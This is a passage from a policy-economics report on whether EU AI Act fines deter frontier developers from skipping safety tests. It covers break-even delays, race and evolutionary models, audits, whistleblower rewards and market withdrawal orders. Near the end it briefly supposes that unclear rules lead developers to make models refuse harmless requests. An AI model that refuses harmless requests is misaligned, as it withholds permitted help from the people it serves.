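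| Current sales divided by the turnover that counts, g | 17.7 | 0.5 days | 0.5 | 19 days |
| Fine as a share of turnover | 0.1% | 0.3 days | 3% | 9.5 days |
| Share of sales lost while waiting, u | 20% | 4.8 days | 5% | 19 days |
| Delay discount, d | 0.3 | 4.6 days | 0.8 | 12.3 days |
| Paid share, a | 0.5 | 6.8 days | 0.9 | 12.2 days |

The sanction probability matters most because its highest value is 56 times its lowest, compared with about 35 times for the growth ratio and 30 times for the size of the fine. If every weakened evaluation ended in a penalty, the break-even delay would be about 47 days, as long as the longest possible wait for GPT-6.2.

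The growth ratio ranges from 0.5, for a company whose sales double before the year used to calculate the fine, to 17.7, which is Anthropic's October rate divided by its 2025 turnover. A quick decision followed by a long appeal is the worst combination for the regulator, because the fine is based on early sales and the company can still pay late.

An AI Act fine of 0.85% of turnover, the equivalent of Meta's record GDPR fine, would cut the break-even delay from 9.5 days to 2.7 days, even for a company with steady sales.

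If every input took the value most favourable to deterrence, the break-even delay would be about 88 days, longer than any of the safety delays of 2026. So the evidence doesn't rule out that the maximum fine would deter a developer from skipping safety work, even when that work causes a long delay. But that would require a fine at the full ceiling and favourable assumptions about detection, court outcomes and growth.

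### Profit, lasting leads and the European market

The formula counts lost revenue, but a developer cares about lost profit. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its sales. If all of that had gone to serving customers, each extra dollar of sales would have left about 45 cents after those costs. Any spending that went to training new models makes the true margin higher, and any share that cloud companies keep of the sales they make for Anthropic makes it lower. At a 45% margin, Anthropic's break-even delay on 2026 turnover rises from 6.3 days to 14.

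OpenAI's accounts are harder to use in this way, because it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of sales in the third quarter. Much of that loss probably comes from research and from serving people who pay nothing, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI gains from extra sales. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The cost of serving the other 91.5% with a new model reduces the profit from releasing it early.

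The estimated gain from avoiding a delay is larger if the lead lasts. The formula assumes that the developer recovers all its customers on the day it releases the model. If a 14-day delay instead drove away customers who account for 1% of Anthropic's sales, and they stayed away for a year, the company would lose $810 million in revenue on top of the $311 million lost during the delay.

Investors seem to expect leads to last. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, an investment firm that put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the share sale, told reporters that he expects most of the value to go to whoever is at the frontier. He has an interest in that view, because his firm is betting that Anthropic will stay there. Anthropic's prospectus, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), also warns that the company's success depends on continuing to develop the most advanced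 models, though companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents.

Anthropic sold shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a delay lowered that valuation by 0.11%, the owners would lose as much as the largest fine the Commission could impose based on the company's 2026 turnover.

The formula assumes that the developer delays the release everywhere. However, European law applies to models on the European market, so a developer could launch in the United States on time and finish the required tests before launching in Europe. It would then lose only European sales. If we assume that Europe brings in a fifth of its revenue, u falls from 10% to 2% and the break-even delay rises from 9.5 days to about 47. The fine is still a share of worldwide turnover, so it deters launching in Europe too early much more strongly than it deters skipping the tests altogether. But a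 developer with customers on both sides of the Atlantic might find it hard to offer them different models.

The calculation also leaves out repeated breaches and orders to withdraw a model. A laboratory that releases four models a year and skips the same test on each gains four times. If the Commission issues a single fine for all four, the break-even delay of 9.5 days applies to their combined delay, which is about 2.4 days per model. An order to take a model off the European market could cost the developer far more than the fine.

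Finally, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It might therefore obey a rule even when breaking it would be cheaper. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does.

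### Paperwork, tests and late releases

Whether the maximum fine is large enough depends mainly on how much it costs to comply with the duty. The table uses Anthropic's estimated 2026 turnover, which gives a maximum fine of $1.6 billion, and the middle values of q for a missing document (0.18) and a weakened evaluation (0.05). It counts lost sales at a 45% margin and treats the release as delayed worldwide.

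| What the developer skips | Gain from skipping it | Expected sanction at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of its training data | $0.5 million (assumed) | $125 million |
| A test it could run while preparing the launch | $5 million (assumed) | $35 million |
| A test that postpones the release by 14 days | $140 million | $35 million |
| Retraining that postpones the release by 47 days | $470 million | $35 million |

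The maximum fine far exceeds the gain from skipping cheap paperwork. The Commission would never impose the full $1.6 billion for a missing summary, but a much smaller fine would be enough. About $6.4 million, or 0.4% of the ceiling, would outweigh the $0.5 million cost of writing the summary, assuming the same chances of escape, appeal and delay.

A summary of training data costs little to write, but publishing it could be expensive because it could help copyright owners decide whom to sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a lawsuit by authors over the use of pirated copies of their books. If withholding the summary lowered the chance of another settlement of that size by ten percentage points, the expected gain would be $150 million, and even the maximum fine would be smaller than that.

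The comparison is closer than the table suggests for a test that doesn't delay the launch. The Commission would have to announce a fine of about $230 million, or 14% of the ceiling, to outweigh the $5 million gain from skipping it. Among the largest GDPR fines whose share of the ceiling is known, only Meta's record fine exceeded 14%.

For a worldwide delay, the expected fine is usually smaller than the gain from skipping the delay. If the fine were the maximum, the chance of a penalty would have to be about 20% to offset the gain from skipping the 14-day delay and 67% for the 47-day delay. The middle estimate of that chance is 5%. If the fine were 28% of the maximum, as Meta's was, the chance would have to be 72% for the 14-day delay, and even a certain penalty would be too small for the 47-day delay.

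The maximum fine is a stronger deterrent if retraining delays only the European launch. With a fifth of its sales in Europe, Anthropic would lose about $28 million by waiting 14 days, which is less than the expected sanction of $35 million at the maximum fine. Waiting 47 days would cost about $94 million, so the company would still gain by launching without the retraining.

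## How fines and safety costs interact when developers compete

This report has so far compared fines and gains as if each developer decided alone. But a developer that loses customers to a rival that skips safety tests may start skipping them too. Rivals' choices can change both the expected sanction, S, and the gain from noncompliance, G.

### How the more profitable conduct spreads

Replicator dynamics is an equation from evolutionary biology in which a type becomes more common when it does better than the average. In a market, the two types are firms that obey a safety rule and firms that break it. A type can spread because its firms grow faster or because other firms copy it.

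Let t be the part of the alignment tax that the law requires, which can be a trivial sum for a document or hundreds of millions of dollars for a long delay. If t is the same for every firm, it equals G. A compliant firm earns M − t, where M is the profit of either type before these costs, and a violator earns M − S on average. When a share x of firms comply, the average profit is M − xt − (1 − x)S, so a compliant firm beats the average by (1 − x)(S − t). The compliant share grows in proportion to that margin, which means that x changes at the rate

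x(1 − x)(S − t).

Biologists call a type's disadvantage its selection coefficient. The selection coefficient against compliant firms is t without a sanction and t − S with one.

If S is constant, compliance spreads to every firm when S is larger than t, even if only a few complied at the start, and dies out when S is smaller, even if nearly all did. The factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed, which is highest when half of the firms comply. If breaking the rule adds ten percentage points to a firm's yearly growth, the compliant firms' share of the market takes about 44 years to fall from 90% to 10%. Change can be much faster when firms copy each other's policies, since a board can change its policy in a week.

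### A regulator with few cases

S is constant only if a violator's chance of punishment doesn't depend on how many others break the rule. A regulator with a fixed staff can't pursue everyone. Suppose it can fine K of the N firms in the market each year, knows who the violators are and picks among them at random. To keep the formula short, suppose also that firms pay the fine, F, at once and in full. There are N(1 − x) violators, so

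S = FK ÷ (N(1 − x)).

When there are K violators or fewer, each is certain to pay the fine F, so the expected sanction S equals F. Compliance spreads when S exceeds the safety cost t, which happens when the share of developers who comply, x, is above 1 − FK ÷ (Nt), where N is the number of developers.

With ten firms, one case a year and a fine of three times the alignment tax (N = 10, K = 1, F = 3t), the threshold is 1 − 3/10, or 70%.

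| Firms that comply | Violators | Chance of a fine for each violator | Expected sanction | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 0.3t | Violation |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 0.6t | Violation |
| 6 | 4 | 25% | 0.75t | Violation |
| 7 | 3 | 33% | t | Neither |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 1.5t | Compliance |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 3t | Compliance |

The same law and regulator can therefore produce full compliance or none, depending on where the market starts, because every additional violator makes breaking the rule safer for the others. A second case a year would lower the threshold to 40%, and a third to 10%, but no number of cases helps if F is smaller than t.

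For a company with Anthropic's estimated 2026 turnover, the maximum European fine is worth about $700 million after appeals and delay. That is five times the gain from skipping a test that would postpone a release by 14 days, and 1.5 times the gain from skipping 47 days of retraining. In a market of ten such companies with one case a year, the threshold would be 50% for the test and about 85% for the retraining.

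This model is simplified, and a market with few firms breaks several of its assumptions. In a market of ten, each firm accounts for ten percentage points of x, so one merger or reckless newcomer can push the market across the threshold. Each firm also has to consider its own effect on the expected sanction. When seven firms comply, a compliant firm that starts breaking the rule becomes the fourth violator, and it gains because it saves t and faces an expected sanction of only 0.75t. Compliance is secure only once eight firms comply. If all ten are breaking the rule, a firm that reforms alone pays t to avoid an expected sanction of 0.3t, so eight would have to reform together.

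### When the cost of safety depends on rivals

The alignment tax may also depend on what rivals do. A developer with a long lead can pause for a month and still have the best product, while one that is level with its rivals may lose customers within weeks.

Anthropic had pledged in its internal safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

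Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

The changed pledge doesn't prove that Anthropic will race whenever it lacks a lead, and the company did pause some training for several weeks in the summer. But the change may have legal consequences, because California's SB 53, which took effect less than eight weeks earlier, makes a developer's published safety promises enforceable. If the old pledge was part of Anthropic's framework, dropping it removed one of those promises. It is not known whether this influenced the decision.

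If the alignment tax falls as more rivals comply, compliance may spread only once enough developers already comply, even if the regulator has unlimited staff. Suppose that complying costs a developer €200 million when every rival breaks the rule and €100 million when every rival obeys, and that the cost falls linearly in between. With a constant expected sanction of €150 million, compliance spreads only if more than half of the market already complies.

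### Restraint without a regulator

Firms that could all lose everything in the same disaster have a reason to slow down even without a fine. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum. Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a constant speed g, below that maximum. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β.

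The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarizes the disaster rate the firms would face by racing. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slow pace, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at every opportunity is not an equilibrium. In between, the firms can sustain either racing or a slow pace. In one of the economists' examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

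As in the ten-firm market, there is a middle range where the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The range has width (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts a firm more. In this range, both firms can prefer the slower path and still race, because neither can get the other to slow down just by slowing down itself.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide a new model until release, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. In much of the middle range, pacing can be sustained only if the rival responds soon enough, but where the hazard is high, it can be sustained however long the response takes.

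Their other paper assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, racing forever can be an equilibrium, even where firms would stop if each could immediately see the other do so. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

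These results apply to dangers large enough to destroy the firms themselves. When harm would fall only on other people, developers still need the threat of a fine or lawsuit as a reason to prevent it.

### One firm's restraint and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, analyzes a similar race using illustrative numbers. Three laboratories choose how much computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race runs from when AI automates software engineering for AI research to when it outperforms top human scientists. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize that is easier to win by arriving early, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three.

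In Gan's model, racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the starting risk is 25%, the rule cuts it to about 4%.

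If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule for all three achieves. A fine that deterred only one of the three laboratories would presumably leave most of the danger in place.

Gan also tests a rule that requires more safety work but doesn't limit speed. When every laboratory has to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the racers increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common pace, it would fall to about 4%. The White House Accord resembles this rule because it sets no speed limits.

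Gan's model probably exaggerates the racers' response. Serving customers earns nothing in the model, so a laboratory loses nothing by taking computing power away from them, whereas a real company would lose sales. The number of competitors also matters a great deal. Two racing laboratories devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50%, and four or five devote the maximum the model allows.

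### Sanctions in race models

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds punishment to an evolutionary model in which two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Safe development costs money and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development is free and moves at a higher speed, s. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability p. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more.

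If skipping safety makes a developer s times as fast, safe development is better for society when p is above 1 − 1/s. But developers who imitate each other end up choosing safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. If p is between them, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if it didn't.

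In this model, rivals impose the sanctions. They might report an offender or refuse to work with it, and both sides lose speed. If the sanction stops the offender completely and the prize is large, safe developers who punish prevail across the whole range between 33% and 78%. Punishment can also slow harmless innovation. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoids this problem in several of the scenarios that Han and colleagues studied.

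The model's sanction takes away time, as an order to suspend a product would. But the model assumes that the punisher sees every unsafe act in the round after it happens, whereas the middle estimate for a weakened safety evaluation was a 5% chance of any penalty.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which the government requires AI companies to hire private inspectors to detect breaches. The inspectors can either pay for good tests or do almost nothing, and the companies see how serious their inspector is before they decide how safe to be. If the government pays inspectors only for the breaches they catch, good inspectors stop investing in tests, because they deter the breaches they would be paid to catch.

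Suppose that good tests cost an inspector €1 million per company and find every breach, and that the government pays the inspector €5 million for each breach found. The inspector profits from testing only while more than one company in five breaks the rules.

Bova and colleagues recommend always paying inspectors unless they miss a breach they should have found. If the fee is €2 million per company, a good inspector keeps €1 million after paying for tests, even if everyone complies. A lazy inspector saves the cost of the tests, but its clients notice and break the rules, and it loses the fee whenever the government discovers a breach. The lazy inspector still earns more if the government discovers fewer than half of the missed breaches. A €10 million fee would lower that threshold to one in ten, although the paper warns that overly generous payments can lead to over-regulation. The paper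 acknowledges that the scheme therefore needs a government that can find some breaches itself.

Most models of this kind assume that the winner takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, objects that several AI products may coexist and that the models leave out users and their expectations. The lead changed hands within weeks in the autumn of 2026, which fits the review's objection. If the prize is smaller than the models assume, developers have less reason to cheat, so the models may overstate the sanction needed.

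### When a weak rule lowers safety

Developers also compete and bargain with the companies that build on their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a safety standard that applies only to those companies can make the final product less safe. In the paper's economic model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts it for a use such as medical screening and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

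These numbers are invented, but the formulas are theirs. Each point of safety brings in €10 million, which the two firms split equally, and adding n points costs a firm n² million euros. Without regulation, each firm adds 2.5 points, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product then has 5 points of safety, and each firm earns €18.75 million.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 4 points of safety, a standard the product already exceeds. The developer can now do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 4 points alone, so safety drops from 5 points to 4. The developer earns half of €40 million at no cost, more than before, while the specialist's profit falls to €4 million.

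| Minimum standard | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | €18.75 million | €18.75 million |
| 4 points for the specialist only | 4 points | €20 million | €4 million |
| 3 points for the developer and 6.5 for the specialist | 6.5 points | €23.5 million | €20.25 million |

The last row shows that standards for both firms can raise safety and both firms' profits at once. Without standards, each firm holds back because it would pay the full cost of extra safety and receive only half of the revenue. The standards commit both firms to doing more. In the full model, where the firms bargain over how to split the revenue, Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring persists across a wide range of settings.

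This happens even though the model assumes that no firm breaks the rules, so a fine large enough to deter everyone would not prevent it. The EU AI Act places duties on both kinds of firm, but those for high-risk uses don't apply yet, so the main burden falls on the developers. In a numerical example in the paper, regulating only the developer raised safety slightly.

### Races played by people and by language models

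Theorists often expect the firm that is behind to take more risks. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms sustain pacing through a strategy in which the follower races until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar case for two states racing towards superintelligence. When the leader fears a catastrophe and pauses, a laggard that fears it less may see a chance to overtake. Their paper is a preprint about governments, which face no fines.

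In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants to play such a race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with their share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

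That setback is much like a fine, since it falls only on the violator and grows with the violations. The table shows a player's expected points over a race of average length, calculated from the rules on the assumption that players never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
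| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a risk of 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each developer does better by matching its rival, so the game has two stable outcomes, as in the market of ten firms.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were about equally common at both levels, which suggests that a harsher penalty doesn't automatically change behaviour when a rival is also playing unsafely.

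Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds by about a quarter, so the player who was behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that ignored players' first moves. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders taking more risks.

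The evidence that people copy a rival's risks is stronger than the evidence about falling behind, despite the paper's title. Both findings come from exploratory analyses of a game in which players risked points, without the lawyers, boards and customers that constrain a company.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven versions of large language models and added races with three to five players. They first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 short questions on the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Models that recited the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking who was ahead or working out expected payoffs. Doing the arithmetic for the models, or just relabelling the answers, could change how they played.

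The language models had no common strategy. Some that played Unsafe about equally often responded differently to the risk level, to the opponent's last move and to being behind. In the larger races, the link between a player's rank and its risk-taking depended on the model and its assigned personality. Adding competitors didn't consistently increase or reduce Unsafe play. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested, so the experiment offers little guidance on how a company that falls behind would act.

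## Ways to raise the expected sanction, and their limits

A developer with Anthropic's sales would gain about $140 million by skipping a test that postpones a release by 14 days. At a 5% chance of a penalty, even the maximum European fine of $1.6 billion has an expected cost of about $35 million. Lawmakers could close that gap with faster collection, larger penalties or more certain detection.

Faster collection would raise the expected sanction the least. If the developer owed interest from the day of the breach, at its own rate of return, the expected cost would rise to about $56 million. If appeals also never reduced a fine, it would reach about $80 million. The two improvements conflict, since a regulator that spends longer on its case is more likely to win the appeal but collects later.

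### Fines tied to the gain or the harm

The Commission could try to take back whatever the developer gained. Article 101 does not list the gain as a factor in setting fines, but the Commission's 2006 guidelines on cartel fines let it raise a fine above the gain when it can estimate that gain. A fine equal to the $140 million gain would barely deter the developer, though, because its expected cost is about $3 million. To deter, the Commission would have to fine the developer 46 times the gain, or about $6.5 billion, which is 12% of turnover and four times the ceiling.

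Courts can set damages at a multiple of the harm in the same way. In a 1998 article on punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, Polinsky and Shavell proposed setting total damages at the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay. If one injurer in four has to pay, that one should pay four times the harm, so that injurers as a group pay for all the harm they cause.

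For AI, nobody knows what value of q to divide by. Estimates for a weakened evaluation run from 0.005 to 0.28, which gives multipliers from 200 down to 3.6. The right multiplier also depends on how the harm came to light. If investigators can easily trace a disaster to a model, its developer was never likely to escape liability, and multiplying the damages by 20 would punish the developer far too much.

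American courts would resist large multipliers anyway. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, while a 5% chance of having to pay calls for punitive damages of 19 times the compensation. In Europe, the Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids disproportionate penalties. The EU's top court has accepted since the Pioneer case of 1983 that the Commission may raise fines to deter, but a company could still ask why it should pay 46 times its gain because the regulator misses other offenders. The economic answer is that the company knew those odds when it broke the rule, but a judge who has to justify one company's fine may find that unconvincing.

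### Penalties that grow by the day

The AI Act's daily penalties cover systems built on a company's own model but not the model itself, and they begin too late to undo a head start.

Lawmakers could instead make the daily fine run from the day of release until the developer runs the missing test. At 5% of daily turnover, a breach that the AI Office discovers after a year would cost a company with Anthropic's 2026 sales about $2.7 billion. Allowing for escape, appeals and delay as before, the expected cost is about $58 million. For a breach that stays hidden for three years, it is about $173 million, which is more than the gain. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty would grow the longer a developer hid the breach.

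The drawback is that the total soon stops reflecting how serious the breach was. Unless the daily rate varied with the duty, forgetting to publish a document would cost as much after three years as skipping a weapons test. A court might also treat a backdated payment as an ordinary fine and apply the 3% ceiling to it.

### Managers' money and liberty

Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the manager who shortened the test may have left with a bonus. A sanction on the manager can be much smaller than one on the company and still deter, because the manager receives only a small part of the company's gain. Connor and Lande valued a year in prison at $6 million. At that value, a 5% chance of a two-year sentence has an expected cost of $600,000, more than a $500,000 bonus for launching on time.

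Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named bank executives personally responsible for specific parts of the bank, and regulators can fine them or ban them from the industry. An executive whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can be sentenced to up to seven years in prison. An AI law could similarly require an executive to sign a statement that the company ran every test in its safety framework in full. Investigators would find it easier to prove that this statement was false than that the company had departed from "the state of the art".

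A company can offset a manager's personal fine by reimbursing him or paying him more for the risk. It can't serve a prison sentence for him, but criminal courts require stronger proof. If his chance of conviction were 2%, the two-year sentence would have an expected cost of only $240,000, less than the bonus. An executive in California also has little reason to fear a European prison. Companies might have someone junior sign instead, or find that careful people refuse the job.

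### Taking a model off the market

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding.

Such an order can cost far more than a fine. A developer that loses a market worth 25% of its revenue for six months loses 12.5% of a year's revenue, about four times a 3% fine. It loses less in profit, because it no longer pays to serve European customers. At the 45% margin assumed for Anthropic, the lost profit is 5.6% of a year's revenue, a little under twice the fine.

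If a six-month order took effect soon after the breach and survived any appeal, its expected cost at a 5% chance would be about $150 million, just over the $140 million gain from skipping a 14-day delay. But the Commission would have to issue such an order every time it would otherwise have imposed a fine.

Six months without any European sales is also an extreme case. An order to withdraw one model leaves the older ones on sale, and the Commission can hardly keep a model off the market after the developer has run the test it skipped. The table compares three orders, using the earlier assumption that customers who switch to older models spend 10% less.

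| Order | Sales lost, as a share of yearly turnover | Profit lost at a 45% margin | Profit lost compared with a 3% fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All European sales, six months | 12.5% | 5.6% | 1.9 times |
| All European sales, 28 days, while the developer runs a four-week test | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.3 times |
| Newest model only, six months | 1.25% | 0.6% | 0.2 times |

A developer that refuses to withdraw its model faces another fine with the same 3% ceiling, so it might find refusing cheaper than complying for six months. Refusal is unlikely but possible, since it would invite further fines and frighten business customers. The order also has to arrive while the model is still competitive. The best model changed every few weeks in the autumn of 2026, while the Commission took 28 months to decide its 2026 case against Google.

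The Commission would also have to accept the damage to European companies that have built products on the model, which is easier when a rival sells something similar. Edwin Weijdema, the Veeam executive quoted by Help Net Security, thinks that an order to stop using a system until its maker proves compliance could hurt more than a one-time penalty. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 produced changes within weeks, so a short order early in a model's life seems credible. A six-month exclusion of a leading American developer does not seem credible, except perhaps after a serious accident.

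### Catching more breaches

Mandatory audits would raise the lowest of the factors, the chance that somebody notices a weakened test. Suppose independent audits of every major evaluation raised it from 0.2 to 0.8. With the middle values for the later steps, q would rise from 0.05 to 0.2. The maximum fine would then roughly offset the gain from skipping a 14-day delay.

The gain from audits disappears if auditors want to please the companies that hire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted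 less. The AI Office could assign and pay auditors in the same way. Repeating their work would be harder, because the result of a safety test depends on the testers' skill as well as on the model.

A resident evaluator, who works inside the company all year, could see the developer cut a four-week test plan to two weeks. The AI Office could then step in before the developer launches and gains a head start. The United States stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Placing two evaluators at each of eight AI developers would take up 16 of the roughly 35 people who work on enforcement at the AI Office. The evaluators might also grow sympathetic to the company staff they see every day, although rotation can reduce this. Most leading developers are American, so European officials could work inside their headquarters only if the companies or Washington agreed.

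Rewards could persuade employees to report what they know. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed 41% of the American health care frauds in the sample, against 14% of those in other industries. Large rewards were available in health care, though other differences between the industries may explain some of the gap.

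At the same percentages, an engineer who reported the short test would receive $23–69 million from a $230 million AI fine. A $1 million penalty under California's law would yield at most $300,000, which may not compensate for a lost career. Large rewards also tempt people to report honest mistakes as fraud, or to delay reporting so that the breach and the reward grow.

Leniency generous enough to make a developer report itself would still leave skipping the 14-day test profitable. A developer that skipped the test expects silence to cost it at most $35 million, so it will confess only if confessing costs less. But if the AI Office charges less than the $140 million gain, a developer can skip the test, launch early, confess and keep the difference. Leniency works better in cartels because each member fears that another will confess first. A whistleblower reward could create a similar race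 between the company and its staff. Leniency also makes sense for an accidental breach, since the developer gained little and an early report helps everyone.

### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded from research on ordinary crime that the chance of being caught deters much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. The strongest evidence is for police presence, while making long prison sentences longer appears to deter little. He found weaker evidence that the chances of conviction and punishment after arrest deter crime. If this carried over to AI, it would favour spending on audits and whistleblowers over litigation.

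But this evidence, like the crime studies that Becker cited, may not carry over to companies, which can ask their lawyers to estimate the likely fine and the chance of having to pay it. *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) found no clear effect from punitive sanctions alone. Regular inspections combined with advice to the industry looked more promising, and a mix of measures worked best. The studies reviewed cover very different offences, so the result is a poor guide to how large an AI fine should be, but it gives little support to relying on a high maximum fine that the regulator seldom imposes.

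### Harm larger than the firm

A developer's size matters when harm determines the penalty, although it doesn't enter the comparison between S and G. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to take care, because it ignores any harm that exceeds its assets.

Suppose that skipping a test adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the company is valued at $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it sold shares, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is $1.5 billion. They would skip a test that cost $3 billion, even if they were certain a court would hold them responsible. The owners of a start-up worth $100 million would skip any test that cost more than $100,000.

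Multiplied damages can't deter a disaster whose ordinary damages would already bankrupt the developer. Lawmakers could require developers to hold minimum assets or buy insurance, but the same disaster could bankrupt the insurer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that developers pay for the uninsurable risk while they still can. This works only if a small accident comes before the large one and a court can judge how bad the small one might have been.

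A fine for skipping the test avoids much of the problem, since the developer owes it whether or not a disaster follows. A company worth $1.5 trillion can pay $1.6 billion, but a fine large enough to deter a small developer might be more than it owns.

### Fines on honest developers

Regulators will sometimes fine a developer that obeyed the law. Let e be the chance of this. Obeying no longer protects a developer completely, so a fine deters only through the difference between the two chances, and the condition for compliance becomes

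(q − e) × a × d × F ≥ G.

With q at 0.05 and e at 0.02, the fine needed rises from 46 to 77 times the gain. If e were as high as q, no fine would deter, however large. Mistaken fines also make compliance more expensive. At the European ceiling, a 2% chance of one would cost an honest company of Anthropic's size an expected $14 million or so per model.

Mistakes are likely while nobody has settled what "the state of the art" in testing requires. A developer unsure what is required may test far more than necessary, make its model refuse harmless requests, or release it late in Europe. Some extra caution is welcome when the risk is a biological weapon, but it is wasteful when an unclear documentation rule keeps a hospital from getting a useful model.

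Clearer rules would help. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant online platforms, the Commission can issue a "specification decision", a technical order that specifies how to comply without finding a breach or imposing a fine. One such decision in July 2026 required Google to share search data with competitors, and another required it to open its Android phone system to rival AI assistants, according to 24 Chasa's *Брюксел променя подхода си за регулиране на големите технологични компании*. A similar decision that fixed the minimum length of a biological test would lower e and make it easier to prove that a developer had shortened the test. But it would go out of date quickly, and some developers would do only what it required.

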